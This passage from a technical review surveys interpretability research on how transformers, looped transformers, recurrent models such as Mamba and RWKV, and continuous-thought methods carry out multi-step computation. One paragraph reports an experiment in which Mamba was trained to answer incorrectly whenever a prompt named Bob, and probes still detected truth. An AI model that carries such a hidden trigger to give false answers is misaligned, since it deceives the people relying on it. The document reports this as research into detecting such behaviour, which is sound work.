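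They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. For each, they looked for a small change to the board that altered the stronger network's choice but had little effect on the weaker one's. They then patched in vectors from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time.

The changed square mattered most in the early layers. The destination of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) became important in the middle layers, and the destination of the immediate move (g6) became important in the late layers. Patching the follow-up move's destination at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

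Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the follow-up square to the square of the immediate move. Setting the single attention weight between these two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The middle layers therefore produce a result at one square that later layers use at another. This supports Sandmann and colleagues' suggestion that the middle layers of this network do useful work that a readout misses.

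The researchers chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to puzzles whose solutions the network had found and then dropped, and argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead, so a network can carry out the right steps and still choose the wrong move.

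### Do longer chains take more layers?

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps directly by generating short stories that combined 2 to 10 family relations. In one story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Every answer was a single token, so the model had to find it in one forward pass.

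They used the logit lens to see at which layer the correct answer first ranked highest. They also used activation patching to follow the information between tokens. After changing one relation in a story, they restored the original vector at one position and layer and measured how much of the original prediction returned:

recovery = (d_restored − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed)

Here d is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. If d is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after the restoration, the restoration recovers 3 of the 6 points lost, or 50%. Recovery at the changed word falls once its information has moved to other tokens, and recovery at the last token rises as the information arrives there.

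Curth and colleagues tested ordinary pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, either changing all weights or using LoRA to add small adjustments to attention only.

| Models | Does the answer become readable later in longer stories? | Do longer stories involve more layers in moving information between tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Only in some larger models | Generally yes |
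| Fine-tuned with LoRA | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned throughout | Yes, especially in larger models | Yes, with more layers overall |

Among the pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B began to give correct answers several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Patching showed that information left the changed word earlier in longer stories. It also reached the last token earlier on average, but not when the stories contained a wider range of relations. These experiments used at most 30 stories per setting.

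Evidence that a model needs more layers for harder questions doesn't by itself distinguish composition from refinement. Suppose every layer raises the correct answer's score by one point relative to the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the correct answer starts two points behind on an easy question and five points behind on a hard one, it takes the lead three layers later on the hard question, even though every layer makes the same change.

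The order in which information arrives is better evidence. In the fully fine-tuned models, information about earlier relations moved into the vectors at later relation words, which suggests that the models combined relations while reading. At the last token, information about the final relation in the story arrived first and information about the opening relation last. Pretrained models showed no consistent order.

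### Why the studies disagree

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models used deeper layers for harder problems or for questions combining more facts. Part of the disagreement probably arises because they averaged their measurements over all the tokens in an answer, including easy ones. Curth and colleagues measured one token that required the whole chain, and suspect that averaging also hid differences in the study by Hu and colleagues.

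The tasks also differ in that the prompt contains every relation in the family stories, whereas the fact-combining questions require the model to recall facts from its weights. Csordás and colleagues took those questions from MQuAKE, the collection in which Liu and colleagues found that answers appeared before the intermediate entities. If a model recalls several hops at once, a four-hop question may not need deeper layers than a two-hop one. Arithmetic may also need fewer successive steps than it seems to. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit, and then combines the results.

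Some of the findings are compatible. In LLaMA 3 70B, Biran and colleagues found both the bridge entity and the answer before layer 31 on average, well within the first half of the stack. The updates that most strongly favoured the answer's token came much later, on average at layer 56 for attention and layer 68 for the feed-forward parts. This closely matches the division between the two halves that Csordás and colleagues saw in the related Llama 3.1 70B. The results from Csordás and colleagues therefore don't rule out a short chain of steps in the first half.

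Training may explain the rest. Csordás and colleagues saw clearer signs of successive steps in small arithmetic models trained to predict only the answer, and Curth and colleagues fine-tuned their models the same way. Full fine-tuning made the models lose their general ability to predict text, and they did worse on stories longer than those in training. The LoRA models kept both abilities, but their earliest layers were still processing words and were not available to combine relations.

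## Models trained to apply the same layers repeatedly

Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers of Zhang and colleagues' small model let it answer two-hop questions it had previously failed. Looped transformers share weights by design, so a fact stored in the repeated block is available on every loop. This also makes them useful for controlled comparisons. Two layers of an ordinary transformer may behave differently because of their weights or the states they receive, but a looped layer has the same weights on every loop, so any difference between its runs must come from its input.

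That input can indicate which loop the model is on. Some designs add a marker for the loop number, and a model may also learn one. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, estimated how strongly training examples affected each loop of a language model with 330 million parameters. The influence grew geometrically from loop to loop, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to represent its own progress.

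### From the Universal Transformer to Huginn and Ouro

Looping goes back to the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) describes the model as applying a single shared layer repeatedly and adding an encoding of the step number. A halting mechanism can end the computation earlier at some positions than at others. The output is a weighted average of the states from all the steps.

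Many later models add separate entry layers (the "prelude") and exit layers (the "coda") around the block. Geiping and colleagues chose this layout for Huginn because the first and last layers of ordinary models differ from the rest, while the middle ones are largely interchangeable. If e is the output of the entry layers, R is the block and s(i) is the state after loop i, then

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

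They compare this to gradient descent, which also repeats a simple operation and needs the data at every step.

Training a block to use its own output was difficult. In Huginn's first large training run, the states of all tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well after 1 loop and after 32. A third run succeeded with different normalization and a lower learning rate. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues backpropagated through only the last eight loops. They also tried giving the block the loop number, but those models could not run for more loops than were used in training.

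*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, which has no separate entry or exit layers. Its whole stack runs four times, and the prompt enters only once, as the starting state. Its developers trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. The table compares these models with two others that researchers often study. Rec-OLMo is an ordinary model that researchers converted into a looped one.

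| Model | Layers in the block | Entry + exit layers | Loops in training | Input supplied on every loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | None | 4 | No |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | None | 4 | No |
| Huginn | 4 | 2 + 2 | 32 on average | Yes |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 8 + 8 | 8 on average | Yes |
| Rec-OLMo | 6 | 4 + 4 | 16 on average | Yes |

The number of loops matters because each one takes time and, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, normally adds its own entries to the key-value cache. Ouro has a trained gate that predicts when to stop. Huginn instead has an optional rule that stops the loop when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive predictions falls below 0.0005. Under this rule, Huginn needed an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics, so the count doesn't simply reflect how much calculation a question requires. It may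 depend more on how much text the model has to take into account. On a set of hard science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

### One looped block against a deeper stack

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared a block of k layers looped L times with the same block run once and with an ordinary stack of k × L separate layers. The looped model does as much computation as the stack but has only as many weights as the single block. The table shows their results for one-layer blocks.

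| Task | Full stack | One layer, run once | One layer, looped to the same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 32 three-digit numbers | 100% (12 layers) | 0% | 99.6% |
| Follow 32 links back through a string of letters | 99.6% (6 layers) | 49.0% | 99.5% |
| Solve small systems of equations | 73.2% (8 layers) | 24.5% | 73.2% |

On these tasks, repetition provides nearly all the benefit of depth. It provides less of the benefit when predicting ordinary text, which also requires a great deal of stored knowledge. Saunshi and colleagues trained language models with blocks of 4 to 12 layers, looped to a depth of 24. All of them predicted text less well than a 24-layer model with a billion parameters, but they came close to it on reasoning tests and sometimes beat it. A penalty that made the layers of an ordinary model more alike also improved its reasoning without making its text predictions worse.

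Looping did less well when Rauba and colleagues trained three small designs with the same recipe and gave each 12 block evaluations. On addition, a stack of 12 separate layers got 80% of the characters right, a Universal Transformer got 66%, and a "tiny recursive model" got 12%. The tiny recursive model keeps one vector for the current solution and another for intermediate work, and updates the intermediate vector several times before each change to the solution.

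The stack and the Universal Transformer copied and reversed text perfectly, while the recursive model got only about 10% of the characters right. Its failure on these easy tasks suggests a problem with training rather than a limit on what its loops can compute. A simpler looped design, which also had two vectors but no inner loop, was among the best. The 14-point gap on addition is also weak evidence against looping in general, because Rauba and colleagues did not tune the training recipe separately for each design. Sesodia and colleagues found that the learning rate alone could determine whether an ordinary 32-layer model learned a task.

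Ouro matches ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Loop the Loopies!* that running its 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 10.4 billion once. By that measure, Ouro saves memory but little or no computation. They also multiply Huginn's 3.5 billion parameters by its number of loops to get 112 billion, but this is too high because fewer than half of those parameters are inside the loop. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model.

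Geiping and colleagues compared Huginn with a twin model that ran the repeated block only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 9.0% of school math problems with written reasoning, and the twin solved 1.8%. The comparison shows that the loops help, but it doesn't control for computation, and Huginn used far more.

Gao and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison using Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model that runs each of its 27 layers twice. It outperformed an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers when both were trained for the same amount of time, rather than with the same amount of calculation. Loopie does about 1.4 times as much calculation per token, but it stores fewer layers, which frees enough memory for the hardware to work more efficiently.

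Loopie runs each layer twice before moving to the next, which *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) calls per-layer looping. In a smaller version of Loopie, per-layer looping overtook looping the whole stack after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that answers multiple-choice questions about short stories. Looping a block of nine layers helped, but looping each layer in place with the same amount of compute removed most of the gain. The paper attributes this to per-layer looping never returning the results of later layers to earlier ones. This matters for questions that require a second lookup, but may matter much less for predicting ordinary text.

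### What happens at a fixed point

A single line of arithmetic shows why a looped model can stop benefiting from more loops. Suppose the state is one number s, the input is 3, and each loop computes

s_new = (s + 3)/2

If a block replaces its state x with (x + 3)/2, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1.5, 2.25, 2.63 and 2.81, and keeps approaching 3. Each loop changes the state half as much as the previous one. The value 3 is a fixed point because the block returns (3 + 3)/2 = 3, so further loops would change neither the state nor any prediction that depends on it. The fixed point may not be the right answer. If the correct value were 4, more loops would bring the state no closer than 3.

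The example also shows why Huginn can start from a random vector. Starting from 100 instead of 0, the state is within 0.1 of 3 after ten loops. This works only because the input enters on every loop. If the model added the 3 once and then kept halving the state, the state would approach 0 for every input, and the model would lose the prompt. If the block added 3 without halving, the state would grow forever.

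Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, tested whether token states settle in eight models. They counted a token's state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first. This was true of 98–100% of tokens in the three models that receive the input on every loop (Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo). Among models that receive it once, the share was 93–96% for Ouro-2.6B but 10–19% for Ouro-1.4B.

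The most likely next token usually stopped changing much sooner. In six of the eight models, the top prediction was already final after the first loop for 76–89% of the tokens in an answer. Huginn reached 33% after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11. Many tokens in any answer are easy to predict, so a loop could be important for the few hard ones and barely affect these averages. But the average number of changes in the top token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of competition math problems.

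If a token's state has settled, later tokens should need only the keys and values from its last loop. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which discarding the earlier loops' entries from the cache hardly changed Huginn's accuracy on school math problems, but Ouro's collapsed. Huang and colleagues also found, in experiments of their own, that training can determine whether a fixed point forms. They trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when the training signal had gone back through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had gone back through only the last two. With the shorter signal, each training step improves the last two loops while treating the earlier state as given, which may be why the block learns to handle states from any loop.

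### A fixed point after every layer

The block in the numerical example could consist of two layers, one that adds 3 and one that halves the result. Once the state has reached 3, the first layer raises it to 6 and the second brings it back to 3. The state changes within each loop but ends every loop at the same value, and each layer's output has its own fixed point.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found such cycles in Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model. They ran each model for 128 loops on school math problems and measured how far the state after each layer was from the state after the same layer on the last loop. The distance shrank quickly in all three, but the state of Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. They also proved that a layer's attention pattern must settle if its input does. Olszowiec and colleagues likewise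 found that attention heads in the last layer of the block kept the same roles from loop to loop in all eight of their models.

Blayney and colleagues tested what makes a state settle by comparing untrained 12-layer models with different designs. The state never settled unless the model received the input on every loop. When it did, the state settled with most types of normalization, but not with the type Ouro uses.

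They then looked for the processing stages that other researchers had described in ordinary models. They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, how well a linear classifier could answer science questions from the state, and how accurate the logit lens was. The stages repeated within every loop instead of stretching across all the loops. In each loop, Ouro's attention changed much as attention does across the full depth of an ordinary Llama model, even though Ouro was trained from scratch. In the converted Llama, the entry and exit layers performed the first and last stages, and the block repeated the middle ones. Huginn's attention did not resemble that of any ordinary model they examined, which they attribute to Huginn's repeated normalization.

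Because Ouro has no exit layers, each loop has to end in a state that the model can turn directly into a prediction. The logit lens becomes less accurate in the early layers of the next loop, apparently because these layers convert the prediction back into a form that the rest of the block can process, and its accuracy recovers by the end of the loop. In Huginn, the classifier became more accurate over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. Huginn therefore improves one representation from loop to loop, although its four layers do different work within each loop. Kapl and colleagues saw something similar in depth-grown models, which repeat a short procedure of distinct steps.

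In a final experiment, Blayney and colleagues controlled stability directly. The state in the numerical example settles because each loop halves it. They fixed the corresponding factor at values between 0.25 and 1 in small versions of Parcae, which they trained with at most 16 loops. With a factor of 0.25, perplexity and the attention stages stayed steady far beyond 16 loops. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and perplexity rose. Stability makes extra loops harmless but doesn't make them useful. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling helps reasoning or restricts it. In theory, looping adds power only if the number of useful loops grows with the length of the problem, so if the state always settled after ten loops, the model would lose that advantage.

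### The search for hidden steps in Huginn

A looped model might use its loops as a hidden chain of thought, with each loop producing the next intermediate result. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this in Huginn. They gave it 2,000 arithmetic problems with one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) * 2, and told it to give only the answer, and it solved 19% of them.

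For the main test, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn had solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2*3+1, for instance, a step-by-step solution should make 6 readable before 7. Instead, both results rose quickly in the rankings during the first few loops, and the final result was ahead from the start. The order reversed around loop 6 in most examples. They suggested that the model might be re-evaluating its answer, but did not investigate further.

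The decoded tokens depended heavily on the layer. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships", while passing the same state through Huginn's exit layers gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the exit layers gave words such as "answer". This makes sense if each layer has its own fixed point, because a readout that suits the state after one layer may not suit the state after another.

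Huginn's scores on school math problems also gave little evidence of hidden reasoning. Without written steps, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. With written steps, its accuracy was 24.9%, so more loops did not replace written reasoning in this model.

The evidence against hidden steps is weaker. A model that fails four out of five simple arithmetic problems may not have learned a procedure for researchers to find. Lu and colleagues also looked only for results that a readout could turn into tokens, and did not change any states to see what the answer depended on. They acknowledge that their tools could have missed a subtler chain.

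### About one step per loop in a small model

Sesodia and colleagues used a task, following links around a 16-item cycle, in which every intermediate result has a known correct value. They trained linear classifiers on each layer's state just before the answer to identify the items along the route. The model's own training had rewarded only its final output.

In a model with a four-layer block and eight loops, the items on an eight-step route became readable in order, at about one per loop, although the first step took about two loops and two later steps shared one. The pace also depended on how many loops the model had in training. With 16 loops of a two-layer block, two of the three models examined again took about one step per loop and finished by loop 12. With only four loops of an eight-layer block, the models took several steps per loop.

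An ordinary 32-layer model that learned the task at a lower learning rate solved it differently. On four-step routes, none of the later items was readable in the first 25 layers, and all of them appeared between layers 26 and 30. When the researchers also trained some of the model's intermediate layers to predict the answer, the items appeared more gradually, as in the looped model. Layers with separate weights can therefore support this gradual sequence, but sharing weights produced it without extra training signals.

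To test whether the looped model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues copied them from a prompt with the same cycle but a different starting item. In two of three models, copying the states after the second loop or later always produced the other prompt's answer, and in the third this happened from the sixth loop on. The models had continued along the other prompt's route, as they should if the state holds the current position. Copying states from a different cycle, a harder test, worked in only one of five models, so the state is not always an interchangeable record of position.

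Sesodia and colleagues suggest several reasons why Lu and colleagues found so little in Huginn. Linear classifiers can detect information that a token readout misses. Huginn's training also varied the number of loops, which makes a fixed schedule of steps hard to learn. Finally, the cycle task has one correct intermediate result for each step, which ordinary text rarely has, and the training on that task covered routes of every length.

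Results from larger models fall in between. In the story-question model, an object's final location became easier to read with each pass through the block. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested Ouro-1.4B on chains in which each line refers to another. The model could follow about 1.6 lines with two loops and 2.3 with three, but no more with four or five. Ouro-2.6B, which runs twice as many layers per loop, reached only 2.7 lines after five loops. The later loops thus repeat the short computation without following the chain further, although the same block did follow it further on the second loop.

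### When later loops undo correct results

A model that doesn't settle can get worse with more loops. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B for six loops instead of four, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0% over 16 loops and didn't fall after levelling off. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) says that performance generally peaks near the number of loops used in training, a pattern researchers call overthinking.

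Such a decline can mean that the model loses a correct answer or never properly computed one. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with small looped models that simulate a simple machine. The prompt gives the machine's rules and 32 inputs, and the model has to work out the machine's state and output after each input. The correct result for input 10 first appears at loop 10, the result for input 11 at loop 11, and so on.

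Models trained to give only the final result after 32 loops were always correct at loop 32, but their accuracy fell to 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. These models received the prompt on every loop, so repeating the input does not guarantee that a model will keep a correct answer in later loops.

Zhou and colleagues almost eliminated the loss by changing which result they checked during training. They still checked one result per example after 32 loops, but chose at random which of the 32 inputs it came from. If they chose input 10, for example, its result had to be preserved for 22 loops after it first appeared. These models kept 99.8% of their final answers at loop 64. Varying the number of loops during training also helped. Sending the training signal through only some of the loops did not help, and two of the three models trained that way never learned the task. This seems to conflict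 with the benefit Huang and colleagues found, but the tasks are very different. A simulation with 32 dependent steps may need a training signal that reaches the early ones, but most predictions in ordinary text probably don't.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the state at input 8, just after loop 8, with one from a run in which the machine was in a different state. They made 237 such replacements across all ten models they tested, and each time the model produced exactly the right results for inputs 9 to 32 given the new state. This is clear evidence of composition, because each loop builds on a specific result from the previous one.

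They also found that an answer can be readable from a position's state before that state is ready for later use. When they froze each state as soon as its answer appeared, accuracy on the final result fell from 100% to about 4–6%, even in models that retained their answers well. Freezing the states four loops later did no harm. Similarly, a maze-solving network from earlier work solved none of 32 mazes with early freezing and all 32 when the researchers waited four more loops. A stopping rule based only on whether a token's prediction is ready could therefore disrupt the computation at other positions.

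Later loops can also damage correct results that the model still needs. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) ran a tiny recursive model on very hard Sudoku puzzles for 72 rounds. The model's accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 rounds and fell to 58.1% by the end. Of the empty cells it had filled in correctly after 36 rounds, 20.9% became wrong at least once in the remaining 36. Most of this damage was temporary, since the number of wrong cells rose by only 0.21 per puzzle over those rounds.

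Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the rule that each loop's output completely replaces the previous state. Their alternative moves the state only part of the way:

h_new = h + γ(z − h)

h is the old state, z is the block's output and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Lys and colleagues damped the loops of ordinary models in a similar way, but this model computes γ on each loop from the block's current and earlier outputs. With this change, only 2.4% of the correct cells became wrong at any point in the last 36 rounds, and accuracy reached 90.9%. The model learned to take small steps once it had solved a puzzle, so a solved board became almost a fixed point while an unsolved one could keep changing.

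## Models that carry a hidden state from token to token

A recurrent network passes its state from each token to the next, whereas a looped transformer repeats its block on one token and normally doesn't pass on the state it builds there. The recurrent network updates its state by the rule s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) is the new input. The previous state, s(t−1), holds everything the network retains from the earlier text, and its size stays the same however long the text gets. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model can process an endless stream with limited storage.

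The hidden state's fixed size also limits recall. A 1,000-bit state can't have a different value for every possible 1,001-bit text, so the model can't repeat all such texts word for word. A transformer avoids this limit because its cache gains an entry at every position.

Classical recurrent networks are also hard to train, because they have to process the text in order and the training signal must travel back through the same chain of updates. If every step multiplies the effect of an early token by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold.

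Mamba avoids the sequential computation by making the update linear in the old state. In the version that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, each entry of the state follows

s(t) = exp(−Δa) · s(t−1) + Δ · b · x(t)

where a is a fixed positive number, while Δ and b depend on the current token. Suppose a and b are both 1. With Δ = 0.01, the entry keeps 99% of its old value and adds 1% of the input. With Δ = 3, it keeps only 5% and adds three times the input. The model can thus skip one token and let the next overwrite what came before. But Δ doesn't depend on the layer's old state, which keeps the update linear and also limits what the model can compute.

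Attention passes information only to higher layers. A recurrent layer also passes information from its own state at one token to its own state at the next, but neither mechanism passes information to lower layers. Each Mamba layer has a separate state, so layer 3 doesn't receive what layer 20 computed at the previous token.

An ordinary transformer is recurrent only in that each token it generates carries a result back to the bottom layer. Its key-value cache does not add any recurrence, because the model can rebuild it in one parallel pass over the text.

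### Transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV

Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design, also have a residual stream to which every layer adds an update. They can therefore refine a prediction from layer to layer while carrying states from token to token. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to three Mamba models and one RWKV model. With the tuned lens, predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, the lenses mostly returned the token the model had just read. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens, so a residual stream that has barely changed from the embedding decodes to the input token.

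So steady improvement across layers doesn't require attention. It may come from residual connections and training to predict the next token, which all these models share. The objections to trained lenses apply here too, so the result doesn't show that each layer refines an existing estimate.

Paulo and colleagues also tried steering the models. They averaged the residual stream over answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average over answers that didn't, and added a multiple of the difference while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. For some behaviours, such as sycophancy, steering had almost no effect in either model.

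A recurrent model can be steered through its hidden state as well as its residual stream. When Paulo and colleagues added a vector to RWKV's state once, just before its reply, the model wrote a story in French about dogs. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every generated token, but a change to the state can persist by itself. Steering both the state and the residual stream had less effect than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because a change to the stream already alters the state.

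In a third test, they trained Mamba to answer incorrectly whenever the prompt contained the name Bob. Linear classifiers trained on easy prompts that named Alice instead could still tell true from false on hard prompts that named Bob, ranking a true case above a false one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for the layers responsible for one task in a 48-layer Mamba model. Each prompt named three friends, repeated two of the names and stopped where the third belonged. The researchers could remove about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy, as they could in GPT-2 Small, but layers 0 and 39 of the Mamba model were necessary.

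They then searched for small sets of layers that could do the task when no other layers moved relevant information between tokens. Many layers were dispensable, and layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets they found. But every set included layers 15 and 39, so the transfer between tokens had a bottleneck on this task. Changing the vectors that entered layer 39's recurrent part could replace one name in the output with another.

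### What the recurrent state holds

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that earlier work on transformers has not addressed how recurrent states store information or how to trace causes across their updates. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, began to address these gaps with the Jacobian lens. This lens measures how a small change to a state alters the final residual stream, averages the result over 1,000 texts, and uses the average to translate the state into tokens. Unlike the tuned lens, it isn't trained to match the model's predictions.

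One test scored the lens from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked known intermediate concepts. In Mamba-2, the recurrent state gave better scores than the residual stream on all six kinds of task. For arithmetic with several operations, the recurrent state scored 0.80 and the residual stream 0.46. For multi-hop questions, they scored 0.56 and 0.48, and combining the two readouts raised the score to 0.68, so each contained information that the other lacked.

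For a prompt about what lies across the northern border of the state that contains the Space Needle, "Seattle" ranked first in one layer's recurrent state from the end of the landmark's name to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer partway through the question and returned at the last word. But for another prompt, which involved the month of the emerald birthstone, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the top 100 in the recurrent state, although the model answered correctly.

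After a list of 80 words, the lens detected about seven earlier words in the states of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, compared with two in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer. Pythia may have retained just as many, because a transformer stores earlier words in its key-value cache, which the lens didn't read.

Evidence that the models use these concepts is weaker. When Wang and Reid swapped one intermediate concept for another in three Mamba models, the new answer appeared in only 6 or 7 of 90 two-hop questions. The unaltered models answered only 20 to 27 of the questions correctly, so there were few correct answers to change. A stronger form of steering often made the models output the concept itself instead of the answer that depended on it. In Mamba-3, steering the recurrent state alone produced the requested answer 16 times, but steering the residual stream as well never did. These results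 are far less clear than those from swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Many newer models combine attention with recurrent layers. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. After each model read a context, the researchers deleted either its key-value cache or its recurrent state, then asked a question. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up an item with only the cache, but scored zero with only the recurrent state.

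The pattern reversed when the instruction was to answer in a certain language. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy with only the state. With only the cache, they fell to about 1%. A model could still name the requested language, but it replied in English.

Deleting half of a model's memory could cause failures because the model has never run that way. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also paired the cache from one context with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the cache's context, in the language requested in the state's context. This is strong evidence that the cache and the state serve different functions in these hybrids. Purely recurrent models do recall some items, so a hybrid may learn to leave exact recall to attention.

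The state also seems to retain the topic of a list better than its items. With only the state, the models often answered incorrectly that "sleep" had been in a list of related words such as "bed" and "pillow".

### Continuous thought

The simplest way to add recurrence to a transformer is to feed its final hidden state back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token and feeding in that token's embedding. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought". After processing the question, the model repeats this step a set number of times and then goes back to generating words.

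The model first learns from written solutions. Training then replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts, starting from the beginning of the solution. Each thought is the input for the next, so n thoughts require n + 1 forward passes in sequence. The table shows results for GPT-2, with six thoughts per problem on both tests. In ProsQA, the model must find a path through a network of logical statements.

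| Method | School math (GSM8K) | Logic (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Pause tokens with the same staged training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Continuous thoughts without staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Pause tokens are filler tokens that carry no result forward. On school math, continuous thoughts scored 10 points higher than pause tokens, so passing the state on helped, though less than written reasoning did. On the logic test, continuous thoughts and pause tokens scored nearly the same, so their advantage over written reasoning must come mostly from the staged training.

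The pause-token results also weaken a well-known interpretation by Hao and colleagues, who compare the model's reasoning to a search that keeps several paths open. Hao and colleagues made the model return to words after one or two thoughts and looked at the probabilities of its next step. In one example, the leading option after the first thought had a probability of 0.33, but after the second thought the model gave 0.87 to a step on a different branch. The model may well work this way, but the pause-token results suggest that it can solve these problems without carrying such a state forward.

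*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) extends the same staged training to dialogue models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Passing results forward at every token

COCONUT carries a state forward only between the question and the answer, but other designs, such as the Recurrent Transformer of Oncescu and colleagues, do so throughout the text. An ordinary transformer layer uses its input to compute the keys and values that later tokens attend to. A Recurrent Transformer layer uses its output instead, so it can build on its own earlier results. The current token's output doesn't exist yet, so the layer computes a temporary key and value for it from the input. The model still keeps an entry for every token, so its memory grows with the text, unlike that of a classical recurrent network.

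Oncescu and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on about 3 billion tokens. A six-layer Recurrent Transformer reached a loss of 2.860. The best ordinary transformer of the same size had 24 layers and a loss of 2.892, which corresponds to about 3% higher perplexity. The comparison holds parameters and text constant but not training time. Each recurrent layer has to process the tokens in order, and a careful schedule reduces the memory traffic but doesn't remove this requirement.

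Recurrence seems to reduce the number of layers a model needs. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), the recurrent models feed the final state from each token into the first layer at the next token. A two-layer model of this kind performed about as well as the best non-recurrent model, which had 16 layers and used similar computation per token.

The Latent Recurrent Transformer (LRT) feeds a high-layer state from each token into every layer at the next token. Huang, He and colleagues introduced it in *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) and report that it generated text only 9% more slowly than an ordinary transformer. In a follow-up, *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), they asked whether extra computation is better used for more layers or for more steps in time. They added a "thought token" with no text after each word. At this token, the model runs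 the previous hidden state through the same layers again, and the final state feeds into the next word.

The table gives the error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better, for models based on 16 and 20 layers.

| Model | 16 layers | 20 layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.818 | 0.788 | 1× |
| Ordinary, with twice the layers | 0.798 | 0.767 | 1.9× |
| Ordinary, looped twice | 0.804 | 0.774 | 1× |
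| LRT | 0.798 | 0.762 | 1.05× |
| LRT with twice the layers | 0.780 | 0.741 | 2× |
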